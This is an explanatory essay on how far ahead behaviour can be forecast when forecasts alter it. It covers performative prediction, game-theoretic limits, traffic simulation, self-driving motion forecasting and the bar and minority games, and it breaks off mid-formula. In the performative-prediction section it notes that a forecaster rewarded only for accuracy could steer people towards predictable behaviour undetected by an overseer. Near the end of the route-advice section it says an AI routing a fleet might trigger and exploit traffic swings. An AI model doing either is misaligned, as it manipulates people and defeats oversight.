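Developers often respond to worsening predictions by retraining a model on recent data, much as the town reuses the latest attendance. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process settles. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

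θ* = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ*)} [ℓ(z; θ)].

No other model would do better on the data that this model's use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Retraining is certain to converge to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data shift when the parameters change by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, determines how precisely the data determine the best model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

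For the pool, the parameter is the forecast. With a squared-error loss, (a − p)², both γ and β equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The first pool has a sensitivity of 0.6, so it meets the condition, while the second has 1.2, so it doesn't. Failing the condition removes the guarantee, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, but it doesn't prove that retraining will fail in every such case.

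The condition is easier to meet if some people never respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the model does not affect a fixed share α of the data, the multiplier shrinks to 1 − α times its original value. In the second pool, if a quarter of the visitors never looked at the forecast, the multiplier would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the forecasts would settle.

All of this assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but adaptive agents can change how they respond. Once visitors notice that a crowded day leads to a high forecast and then a quiet day, some will start coming after crowded days whatever the forecast. The function a(p) then changes, and a convergence condition based on the old function no longer applies.

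### Correct forecasts that explain nothing

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one, because a different model would produce different data. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable model predicts 62.5%, which matches how often heads then comes up. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 66.7%, although heads comes up only 63.3% of the time. Its squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because its prediction moves the chance of heads further from 50%, which makes the result easier to predict.

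The gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable model has a higher loss than any other model.

Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an efficient method can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if small changes in the forecast can make outcomes jump and the forecaster doesn't know beforehand how outcomes will respond. The method makes a series of forecasts, corrects them as outcomes arrive, and then picks one of the resulting forecasting rules at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The guarantee requires outcomes to be bounded and the response to a given forecast to stay the same.

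A forecast that changes the behaviour it predicts may be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. If an event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces, announcing 50% is perfectly calibrated because the event then happens half the time, but it does not distinguish the cases where the event will happen from those where it won't. Announcing 100% would remove all error by making the event certain.

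A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore has a reason to steer people towards predictable behaviour. An overseer who only compares its forecasts with outcomes can't detect such steering because, as Perdomo observes, the data can look the same as if the forecaster were very good and had no influence.

### Why rational players can't always predict each other

The town could avoid the problem by keeping its forecast secret. An agent that has to act on its forecast can't keep it secret, because other agents see what it does. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) proved that in some games this makes even the next move unpredictable to the players.

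Their example is matching pennies, played once a day. A is the player who wants the coins to match, and the prize depends on how they fall:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a Coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

Each player knows how much it likes each prize, but not how much the other player likes them. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days and tails is next. A predicts tails and so plays tails. But if B can predict A equally well, B expects tails from A and switches to heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same happens with any pair of definite moves, because one player would always want to change. Both can predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other knows the probabilities.

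A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both moves are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose B expects heads from A with probability 0.127. B's two moves are then equally good only if

0.127 u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink Coke) + 0.873 u(buy milkshake),

where u measures how much B likes each result. Foster and Young assume that nature draws these values once, from a continuous range. Given any three of them, only one exact value of the fourth satisfies the equation, and the probability of drawing it is zero.

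B's forecast can't adjust to make the equation hold. A doesn't know B's tastes, so A's behaviour can depend only on A's own tastes and the moves both have seen. B's forecast of A therefore depends only on those moves and B's initial beliefs, so only a finite number of forecasts are possible on any given day. The chance that any of them makes B exactly indifferent is still zero.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round's prize. Patient players might settle into a predictable pattern of threats and rewards, so the general proof needs another step. Suppose both players forecast accurately many rounds ahead. The game is almost zero-sum, and each player can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin, so neither can expect to gain much more than zero in total. If one were about to make a nearly certain move, the other would predict it and could win more than that total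 in a single round. So both must choose at random round after round, which again requires them to be exactly indifferent between their moves.

Foster and Young's theorem applies when small private differences in taste alter the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every move some probability. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the opponent's true ones falls to zero, so occasional misses are allowed. Foster and Young proved that, for almost all tastes, at least one player never learns to predict, whatever learning rule the players apply to the moves they see. In the published abstract, they put the failure rate at "a positive fraction of the time". By this standard, at least one player cannot dependably forecast even one round ahead.

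The proof requires perfectly rational players. A player who chooses almost at random when two moves are nearly as good doesn't have to be exactly indifferent between them to randomise. Many of the learners whose play can become chaotic choose this way. Language models also choose partly at random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The result also depends on conflict between the players. If two drivers both want to keep to the same side of the road, and each expects the other to keep left, both have a reason to keep left and both predictions come true.

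### The grain of truth

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1993. Their players start with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using and revise these probabilities after every round. If the players' initial beliefs give the opponent's actual strategy a probability above zero, a condition called a "grain of truth", then with probability one they learn to predict each other.

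A very small grain is enough. Suppose a player initially gives the opponent's true strategy a probability of one in a million, and that strategy is deterministic. The probability the player assigns to the opponent's whole sequence of moves can then never fall below one in a million. It at least halves each time the player gives the opponent's actual move a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen at most 19 times, however long the game lasts.

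The economist John Nachbar objected that players may be unable to hold beliefs that meet the condition. Foster and Young give an example in which each player believes the other chooses moves by tossing a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. Each player estimates that bias and then makes whichever move looks better, even if only slightly. Neither player is therefore choosing at random, so both ruled out the other's actual behaviour from the start. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) describe the underlying problem as circular, because one player's beliefs must include the other's true beliefs about it, which must in turn include the first player's beliefs.

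Foster and Young's theorem strengthens the objection. Beliefs with a grain of truth would lead to good predictions, but in these games rational players almost never predict well. So whatever beliefs the players hold, those beliefs contain a grain of truth for at most a negligible set of preferences.

Researchers have since found idealised agents that meet the condition. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if that program consults the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent considers every world that a program could describe, including worlds that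 contain the agent itself, and gives simpler worlds more weight. These agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

These agents can also treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If two copies of an agent face the same choice, each can expect the other to choose as it does, which helps when both gain from cooperating.

This result doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because programs can describe only a countable set of tastes, and tastes drawn from a continuous distribution almost never fall in such a set. The result shows that mutual prediction is logically possible, but no real computer could run these agents exactly, so it gives no forecast horizon for any existing system.

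### What an outside observer can still predict

Foster and Young limit their conclusion to the players. An outside observer may still find regular averages in the same game. Their example is fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player uses the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a forecast and makes the best reply to it. In games like matching pennies, the players' long-run frequencies approach an equilibrium, as those of low-regret learners do in zero-sum games.

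An overseer who knows both players' tastes can calculate those frequencies. Suppose B values the chips at 2 and the Coke at 1, and values having to buy a prize at −1. If A plays heads with probability p, B's two moves are equally good when

−p + 2(1 − p) = p − (1 − p),

which gives p = 0.6. Under fictitious play, A will therefore play heads about 60% of the time in the long run. A can't calculate this figure in advance, because it depends on B's tastes. The overseer can forecast it from the start and for any distant date.

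An overseer who also knows the learning rule could calculate each individual move, since fictitious play involves no chance apart from ties. This path forecast would have a very long horizon, even though the players can't reliably predict the next round. The overseer has this advantage because it knows more than either player and doesn't have to make a move that reveals its forecast. If it published the forecast, the players could respond and the advantage would shrink.

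Averages are provably regular for fictitious play in such games, but Foster and Young's theorem doesn't show that they are regular for every way of learning.

### Whether skill on past data is enough

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend this concern to highly capable AI. They call approaches to AI design solipsistic if they treat the world as something that doesn't respond to the system, such as training on fixed text datasets and testing on fixed benchmarks. In the limiting case, this would produce an AI that could anticipate every sequence of events except those that include the response to its own deployment.

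They also argue that such a system can undermine itself. Suppose a change in its behaviour would add 3 to its payoff if everyone else behaved as before, but provokes reactions that reduce that payoff by 5. The gain estimated from past data is 3, but deploying the change produces a loss of 2. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs if other agents' reactions are harmful to the system and strong enough. The proof doesn't establish how often real reactions meet those conditions, and some reactions help, as when a partner learns to cooperate.

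The most serious objection, which Trivedi and colleagues discuss, is that a sufficiently capable system could model the reactions too. Other agents would then only make prediction harder, and greater scale would eventually overcome the difficulty. They reply that if the system models an opponent who is modelling it back, the chain of models never ends, so any real system must cut it short by treating someone's behaviour as fixed. They cite epidemics, where people change their behaviour in response to forecasts, and financial markets, where trading rules can stop working once others know them.

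The objection is stronger than this reply implies. The town needs only a few days of attendance figures and a cautious way of updating its forecasts, not a theory of what visitors think about them. Perdomo's method also works without a model of anyone's reasoning. Past data may even contain people's reactions to earlier, similar systems. But both methods learn from what happens after a forecast is in use, which supports the narrower claim that predicting past data well doesn't by itself mean predicting how people will respond to something new.

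Learning from experience is harder when the other agent remembers what the learner has tried. Loftin and Oliehoek describe an agent, Alice, who has one of two possible partners but doesn't know which. Each partner cooperates as long as Alice always makes the move it expects, and otherwise settles permanently for a poorer result. The two partners expect different moves, so whichever move Alice makes first permanently rules out cooperation with one of them. If the payoff is 2 for cooperation and 1 after a mistake, the best average payoff she can guarantee is 1.5.

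Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learning rule does as well as the best fixed choice against every forgiving partner, even though such a partner would eventually cooperate with any fixed choice. The partner can keep increasing how long Alice must stick to one choice before its behaviour settles, so she never learns that choice's long-run value.

The benefit of modelling others may also depend on how many of them do the same. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* simulated agents that competed for a resource and acted on their own predictions. A few predictive agents among many simpler ones got more of the resource, and better predictors gained more. The more predictive agents got less when many others were predictive too, and even a little foresight made the group unlikely to settle. An overseer who tested one such agent among simpler competitors would therefore overestimate how well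 it would do against competitors that also predict.

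## How far ahead road traffic can be predicted

Drivers constantly respond to one another, and researchers have recorded and simulated their behaviour closely enough to see where forecasts fail. How far ahead traffic can be predicted depends on the time scale of the process being forecast. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) orders traffic processes by how long they typically take: about ten seconds for accelerating and braking, ten minutes for a stop-and-go wave, an hour for the rush-hour peak and fifty years for changes in the population. A self-driving car needs to forecast the next few seconds to avoid nearby vehicles, and the next hour to estimate when it will arrive.

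### A traffic jam from four rules

The Nagel-Schreckenberg model, published by Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg in 1992, is a very simple simulation of congestion. It divides a single-lane road into cells of about 7.5 metres, the space that one car takes up in a jam. Each cell is empty or holds one car, and each car has a whole-number speed from 0 to 5 cells per second. A car's gap is the number of empty cells in front of it. Every second, all cars follow four rules at the same time:

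1. Accelerate: a car below top speed goes one unit faster if its gap is larger than its current speed.
2. Brake: a car whose gap is smaller than its speed slows down to a speed equal to the gap.
3. Hesitate: with probability one half, a moving car slows down by one more unit.
4. Move: each car advances by as many cells as its speed.

The third rule stands for several human habits at once, including uneven speed on an open road, slow acceleration and braking too hard.

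In the table, four cars start at top speed with five empty cells between them, and A is in front. To keep the example short, only one car hesitates each second, in the order A, B, C, D. Each entry gives the car's cell, with its speed in brackets.

| Second | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (5) | 6 (5) | 12 (5) | 18 (5) |
| 1 | 5 (5) | 11 (5) | 17 (5) | 22 (4) |
| 2 | 10 (5) | 16 (5) | 20 (3) | 27 (5) |
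| 3 | 15 (5) | 18 (2) | 24 (4) | 32 (5) |
| 4 | 16 (1) | 21 (3) | 29 (5) | 37 (5) |

After A hesitates, B has only four empty cells ahead, so it brakes from 5 to 4 and then hesitates down to 3. C has to brake to 3 and hesitates down to 2. By the time D has slowed to 1, A has been back at top speed for three seconds. If B, C and D hadn't hesitated, each would have slowed to 4 for a single second. If the gaps had been one cell longer, B wouldn't have had to brake.

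### Predictability near full capacity

Nagel and Rasmussen (1995), in *Traffic at the edge of chaos*, ran this model on a closed loop and varied the density, the share of cells that hold a car. Flow was highest at a density of 0.086, or one car for every 11 or 12 cells, when about 0.318 cars passed a fixed point each second (roughly 1,145 an hour). The traffic in the table is about twice as dense.

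To measure how predictable journeys were, Nagel and Rasmussen timed every car over a stretch of 100 cells for 100,000 steps. The average travel time and its relative spread hardly changed up to a density of about 0.09. Above that density, the spread rose steeply and reached its maximum near 0.11. They conclude that travel time is predictable to about 3% just below capacity, but only to 65% or worse just above it.

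These percentages are the standard deviation of travel times between vehicles, divided by the average. They show the typical error of a baseline that forecasts the average travel time for every car, but not how forecast error grows with lead time. This baseline is equally accurate a minute ahead and a day ahead, as long as the density stays the same. For a user who tolerates a 10% error, it is accurate enough at any lead time when traffic is just below capacity, but not at any lead time when traffic is just above it.

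When traffic is above capacity, a forecaster can try to improve on a forecast based on the average by using the current locations of jams. Kesting and colleagues note that stop-and-go waves travel at a characteristic speed, so their positions a few minutes later should be partly predictable. The current locations become less useful as old jams dissolve and new ones form, but Nagel and Rasmussen didn't measure how soon that happens.

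The timed stretch was also short, at about 750 metres. On a longer trip, long delays on some stretches are partly offset by short delays on others. If the delays on ten successive stretches were independent, a spread of 65% on each would shrink to about 21% for the whole trip. But one long jam can cover several stretches, so the real spread would shrink less.

### Slowing one car by one unit

Nagel and Rasmussen also describe a perturbation test, which physicists call damage spreading. They take two identical copies of the traffic and slow one randomly chosen car by one unit in one copy. For a fair comparison, the random hesitations in both copies must match wherever the change hasn't reached.

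The slowed car causes a jam. Once the jam has dissolved, the damage extends from the slowed car to the last car the jam caught, and its length is proportional to how long the jam lasted. The damage therefore grows roughly in proportion to time. The formula for exponentially growing errors doesn't fit this growth, and a Lyapunov exponent would be of little use for estimating how far ahead traffic can be predicted.

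Density determines how long the growth continues. In light traffic, the jam soon dissolves and affects few cars. Jams last longer as density approaches a critical value. Above that value, the average jam never dissolves, so a one-unit change to one car eventually alters the position of cars everywhere on the road.

This clear threshold appears only when jams rarely start by themselves. In the full model, cars on an open road also slow down at random, so new jams keep forming and limit how far any one disturbance can be traced. Nagel and Rasmussen therefore conclude that traffic at maximum flow is near the critical point but not exactly at it.

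In very dense traffic, the extra jam is one among many. It changes which cars stop and when, but not the statistical properties of the traffic. A traffic authority could therefore still forecast the average flow from the density, even if it had lost track of individual jams. This assumes drivers keep following the same rules, but Kesting and colleagues cite observations that people drive differently after being stuck in congestion for a while.

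### Managing traffic towards capacity

Traffic managers try to get the most out of existing roads, for instance by moving cars from crowded routes to empty ones. Nagel and Rasmussen argue that this brings more of the network close to maximum flow, where travel times start to become erratic. Better management would then make traffic both faster and less predictable.

The test used a small simulated network. Every day, 16,000 drivers travelled from A to B, either on a direct road with a bottleneck near the end or on a detour more than six times as long. Another 16,000 drivers used part of the direct road on their way from C to D. Each A–B driver remembered the latest travel time on each route and had a 95% chance of choosing the route with the lower total of time and toll, and a 5% chance of choosing the other. After day 100, a toll on the direct road rose whenever the density before the bottleneck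 exceeded 0.10 and fell whenever the density dropped below 0.06.

The toll sped up trips on the direct road for both the remaining A–B drivers and the C–D drivers. The spread of travel times between vehicles rose from about 11% to 42% on the direct road and from about 2% to 12% on the detour. Travel times also seemed to vary more from day to day.

This supports the claim, but it comes from one simulation run, and the reason differs slightly from what "pushing roads towards capacity" suggests. The toll reduced the density on the shared part of the direct road to about 0.11, where the spread was largest in the loop experiment. This replaced heavy congestion, in which everyone was slow, with faster but less even traffic. Some of the rise may also come from dividing the spread by a shorter average time. A driver with a deadline could be better off with the toll, even though a forecast of the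 trip would have a larger percentage error.

*Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, 2026) suggests that good traffic control doesn't have to make trips less predictable. In simulated networks of 16 intersections, it compares five kinds of control: roundabouts, traffic lights on a fixed schedule, lights that extend a green phase while cars keep arriving, and two "self-organising" systems in which each set of lights responds to local traffic. Each combination of conditions was simulated ten times, with each run covering four hours of traffic.

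On a regular grid, the standard deviation of trip times was about a third of the average under every kind of control, so the kinds that made trips faster on average also made their times more predictable in minutes. Some of the spread comes from differences in trip length, which a forecaster who knows the route could allow for.

On an irregular grid, the relative spread grew with the load under roundabouts, fixed lights and lights with extendable green phases. All three followed much the same curve, so unpredictability depended mainly on how congested the network was and much less on which of the three controls was used. The two self-organising systems kept traffic moving, and their spread stayed below half the average at every load. The choice of control still mattered near breakdown, where trips through roundabouts were less predictable than trips with the same average time under one of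 the self-organising systems.

Both studies fit the explanation that trips become less predictable as a road gets closer to breakdown. Control can bring it closer by filling spare capacity, or keep it further away by letting the same demand pass with less congestion. The newer study tested only the second effect, because Dailisan and colleagues fixed every vehicle's route, so drivers couldn't switch routes in response to better conditions.

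The irregular network of roundabouts broke down when demand averaged over time reached about 3.1 times its base level, whether the ten-minute surges in demand were small or large. An overseer could therefore use average demand to forecast whether the network would break down, without having to predict any single queue. This works less well close to the threshold, where repeated runs with the same settings often ended differently in tests that varied the speed limit.

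### Forecasts for the next hour

Agent-based traffic simulators represent every traveller separately. MATSim, a widely used one, starts with a road map and a population whose daily trips come from census data and surveys. It simulates a day, scores each person's schedule, alters some to improve them, and repeats this until the schedules settle. The result is a typical day, which doesn't show whether today's jam will start early or last longer than usual.

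*Variational Inference with Agent-Based Models* (Dong, 2016) added live observations to make forecasts up to an hour ahead. Dong used MATSim simulations to calculate how likely a vehicle on one road is to move to each neighbouring road in the next time step. The method estimated how many cars were on every road from the positions of a few tracked vehicles, then projected that estimate forward one step at a time. Tracking every possible combination of vehicle positions would be impossible, so the method treated each vehicle as responding only to the average effect of the others.

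The test used the movements of more than 500 taxis in San Francisco over 30 days. Dong selected the 20% of trips for which current traffic predicted the actual travel time least accurately. On these trips, assuming that traffic would stay as it was at departure gave an average error of 35%, and forecasting the traffic reduced it to 29%. This gives the forecast a score of 0.17 relative to the baseline, where 1 would be perfect.

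The real advantage may be smaller, because Dong chose trips on which the baseline had done badly, and almost any other method would tend to look better on them. The published comparison also combines trips of different lengths, so it doesn't show at what lead time within the hour the simulator stops being useful.

Some traffic simulators repeat a day until route choices settle. Nagel and Rasmussen warn that the choices may never settle when roads are near capacity, because random variation in traffic can be larger than the changes from one repetition to the next. They leave open whether averaging many runs would solve the problem.

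### When drivers follow the same advice

A travel-time forecast can also become wrong because drivers use it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a northern and a southern route, and each route takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. One day 600 drivers go north, so the northern route takes 26 minutes and the southern route 24. An app shows these times to everyone, and half of the northern drivers switch. The next day the southern route has 700 cars and takes 27 minutes instead of the 24 the app showed.

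If half the drivers on the slower route switch every day, the northern route ends up alternating between about 667 and 333 cars, and the app's time for the recommended route is wrong by more than three minutes. If only a tenth of them switch, the route alternates between about 526 and 474 cars, and the error is half a minute. The app is therefore much more accurate when few drivers follow its advice. Fast learners overshot in the same way in the two-road game, but here the cause is a shared source of information.

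Advice that avoids overshooting may still make traffic less predictable. Nagel and Rasmussen expect better-informed drivers to spread out over the network until no one can save time by switching, leaving fewer roads with spare capacity to absorb a disturbance. Dong warns that decisions based on current travel times can sometimes lead to a breakdown of the whole system. Neither study tested its warning on real drivers who shared the same advice.

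Nagel and Rasmussen also point out that when travel times are partly random, a driver might gain by triggering a day-to-day swing in traffic between two routes and then exploiting it. A single car could hardly do this, but an AI agent that routes a large fleet might. It could then forecast the swing better than the road authority, because it would already have chosen its own cars' routes.

### Predicting single vehicles over eight seconds

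Driving software has to forecast where individual road users will be. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that does this at the self-driving company Waymo. Each model receives the last five seconds of movement of the surrounding road users, along with the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. For each of eight road users, it assigns a probability to every small movement in a fixed list and draws one according to those probabilities. It then uses all eight movements as input for the next step, much as a language model adds one word at a time, and repeats this until the forecast covers 11 seconds.

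The result is one possible future. The software generates many of these and groups similar ones into a few representative paths, each with a probability. A car approaching a junction might have one path that goes straight on and another that turns left.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, is a standard test for such models. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) introduced it with the task of forecasting eight seconds ahead. A model may submit six paths, and only the one closest to what happened counts towards its distance error. For vehicles, a single path that assumed constant speed and direction was off by 11 metres on average over the eight seconds. The best 2021 model, which was allowed six paths, was off by 1.34 metres.

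Many published results combine several lead times into one number. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (Steiner, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for each lead time, using a small model tested on nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving. The table also gives the 2021 results of a simple model without a map for pairs of vehicles chosen because they interacted.

| Best of six forecasts | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
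|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues, average error | 0.29 m | 0.42 m | 0.59 m |
| Steiner and colleagues, final error | 0.54 m | 0.95 m | 1.75 m |
| Interacting pairs in 2021, average error | 0.65 m | 1.59 m | 3.81 m |

The data and models differ, so the table doesn't measure progress since 2021, but it does allow a rough estimate of a horizon. The model that Steiner and colleagues tested has a horizon of just over five seconds if the tolerance for the final error is one metre, and longer than the eight seconds tested if it is two metres.

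The final error grows faster than linearly with time but slower than exponentially. Its average exponential growth rate is 0.28 per second between three and five seconds, but only 0.20 per second between five and eight seconds. Extrapolating the early rate would therefore underestimate how far ahead traffic can be predicted when large errors are acceptable.

These horizons are too optimistic for a car that has to act on the predictions. Scoring uses only the best of six predicted paths, chosen after the outcome is known, but the car has to decide beforehand how much weight to give each one. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* shows that the distance error keeps falling as a model submits more paths, even if the model can't distinguish likely paths from unlikely ones.

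More recent errors on the Waymo data look similar. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports an average error of 0.53 metres, a final error of 1.08 metres and a miss rate of 12.4% for a single model on the 2024 version of the benchmark. A miss means none of the six predicted paths was close enough to the true one. As *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the usual Waymo figures average the results at three, five and eight seconds, so they can't show how fast the error grows.

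Miss rates can hide that growth even when they are reported by lead time. In the test by Steiner and colleagues, the miss rate was 16% at three seconds, 15% at five and 16% at eight, although the final error more than tripled. The benchmark allows larger errors at longer lead times, so the miss rate can stay level while errors grow.

### Will larger models see further?

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving and found that prediction errors fell steadily as computing power increased, though the improvement slowed slightly. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

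The remaining error might be the part of human driving that no model can predict from the available information. Baniodeh and colleagues also give other possible causes, including too little data, repeated use of the same examples and missing details about each scene. For example, a model that receives only position, size, speed and heading can't use a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. The levelling-off could therefore be a limit of these inputs rather than of traffic. The measure covers the whole 11 seconds, so it doesn't show how many seconds of useful forecast extra computing power would add.

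The models predicted the recording car's path more accurately than the paths of other vehicles. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this to better data, since the car measures its own position and movement directly instead of estimating them from outside.

### When the car's own action changes the traffic

The error figures above come from open-loop tests, which compare the software's forecast or plan with a recording. The software's decisions cannot change what happens in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, and each decision affects the situation it faces next.

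Suppose a human driver in a recording slowed down and a van merged in front. Software that has learned from many such scenes may correctly predict the merge. But if the software is driving the car and keeps its speed, a real van driver would probably wait, and the forecast would be wrong. In a replay, the van merges anyway, so the forecast matches the recording even though it was accurate only for the human's action.

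*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* estimates how common such dependence is. A model predicted one road user's path twice, the second time given what another would do. The researchers measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. It exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in the interactive part of the dataset and 48% in the standard part. The change does not all come from one road user influencing the other. If two cars are waiting at the same red light, learning that one will move off makes it more likely that the other will too, though neither causes the other to move.

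A simulated car can also drift away from situations it has learned to handle. If it steers slightly too far left, its next view of the road differs a little from anything in the human recordings. Its next decision may then be worse, and the errors accumulate. Wang, Jiang and colleagues call this the snowball effect in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), and suggest it as one reason why a car with good open-loop results can still drive badly.

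Published results for seven driving systems show no significant correlation between a system's distance from the human's recorded path and the quality of its closed-loop driving. UniAD had the smallest distance error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt, which drove best, had an error of 0.92 metres. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the error alone is a poor guide to which system drives best.

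Wang and colleagues also examined a better open-loop measure, a score that rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road. It ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving did (a rank correlation of 0.90). One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety results on recorded traffic but fell from third place to fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because the closed-loop test penalised slow driving.

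*LaWanle* (2026) cites a test with 28 kinds of difficult traffic events. The best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62% of cases, while a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%. Better open-loop scores didn't reliably lead to better results on this test.

The most important contrary evidence comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, whose models' open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell together as they increased the computing power used for training. They argue that earlier comparisons mixed systems with different designs and training goals, while theirs changed only the scale. Open-loop accuracy may therefore track progress well within one family of models but be a poor way to choose between families.

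They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A model that predicts human driving better will almost automatically do better on the progress criterion, so some of the agreement comes from how they defined failure. The simulated car also made forecasts many seconds long but replanned every tenth of a second, so it could correct many mistakes before they mattered.

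### Simulated drivers that react

Closed-loop tests of self-driving cars need other road users who respond to the car. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays recorded traffic, so the other road users move realistically but don't react to the car. Road users controlled by software can react, but perhaps not as people would. A developer who tests with them therefore relies on a forecast of human reactions.

Waymo's Sim Agents challenge compares programs that simulate road users. According to *ECoSim* (2026), each program has to simulate up to 128 road users for eight seconds and produce 32 different futures for each scene. The main score measures how probable the recorded traffic is according to those futures, using features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and distance to the edge of the road. It therefore mostly rewards an accurate aggregate forecast of the distribution of behaviour, rather than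 one accurate path.

*AutoWorld* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.7865. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for another program, SMART-R1. SMART-R1's closest simulated future was on average 1.30 metres from the recorded one. The paper's own program scored 0.7145, with a distance of 1.80 metres. It fell furthest behind on collisions and leaving the road, which is consistent with errors accumulating over the eight seconds.

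A higher realism score doesn't guarantee better driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a program trained on 52 days of human driving with programs that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The program trained on human data had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often and completed fewer tasks. The recordings behind such scores also capture only how people responded to the vehicles that were there, so they can't show how people would respond to a new car that brakes earlier or merges more boldly. The car's developer needs to know this before putting it on the road.

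## How far ahead markets can be predicted

Traders deliberately act on predictable price changes to make money, and in doing so they spoil the forecast, as drivers do by accident when they avoid a predicted jam. If many traders expect a share to rise tomorrow, they buy it today, and the price rises today instead. Patterns in prices therefore tend to fade as more traders find them.

### The El Farol bar problem

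*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) illustrates the basic difficulty using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and all they know is how many came in past weeks. Any forecast they all shared would be wrong, because they would all go if it predicted a small crowd and all stay home if it predicted a large one. No single forecasting method can therefore work for everyone.

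In Arthur's simulation, each person has several simple predictors of attendance at a bar and follows whichever has been most accurate so far. If attendance was 22 two weeks ago and 35 last week, one predictor repeats last week's figure and forecasts 35, another repeats the earlier figure and forecasts 22, and a third subtracts last week's figure from 100 and forecasts 65. People following either of the first two go to the bar, while those following the third stay home.

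Regular cycles soon disappeared. If attendance peaks every third week, people whose predictors detect the cycle stay at home that week, which removes the peak. Average attendance always settled at 60. If 70% of the predictors in use kept forecasting more than 60 visitors, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then prove accurate, so more people would use them and go to the bar. The predictors in use kept changing, although on average 40% of them forecast more than 60 visitors and 60% forecast fewer.

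Average attendance can therefore be predicted any number of weeks ahead, even though the visitors keep having to replace predictors that stop working. This depends on the visitors using different predictors. If all 100 people used the same one, the bar would be either full or empty every week. As with fictitious play, an overseer who knew everyone's predictors could also calculate each week's attendance.

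Real people behave similarly in experiments where they repeatedly choose between options that can become crowded. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) reports that the number of players choosing each option often comes close to equilibrium quickly, although individual players generally don't follow equilibrium strategies. Telling players more about one another's choices sometimes lowered their average payoff.

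### The minority game

In 1997, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into a simpler model called the minority game. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues describe it as a toy market. In every round, each agent buys or sells one item, and the smaller group wins because the price is high when buyers outnumber sellers and low when sellers outnumber buyers.

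The number of agents, N, is odd, so there can't be a draw. Buying counts as +1 and selling as −1, and A is the sum of all the choices. Agents can see which side won in each of the last M rounds, which gives P = 2^M possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists one action for every history. Each agent receives a few strategies at random, usually two, and scores each by how well it would have done, even if it wasn't used. The agent then plays its highest-scoring strategy.

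To measure how much the history reveals about the next round, researchers use the predictability

H = (1/P) Σ_μ ⟨A|μ⟩²,

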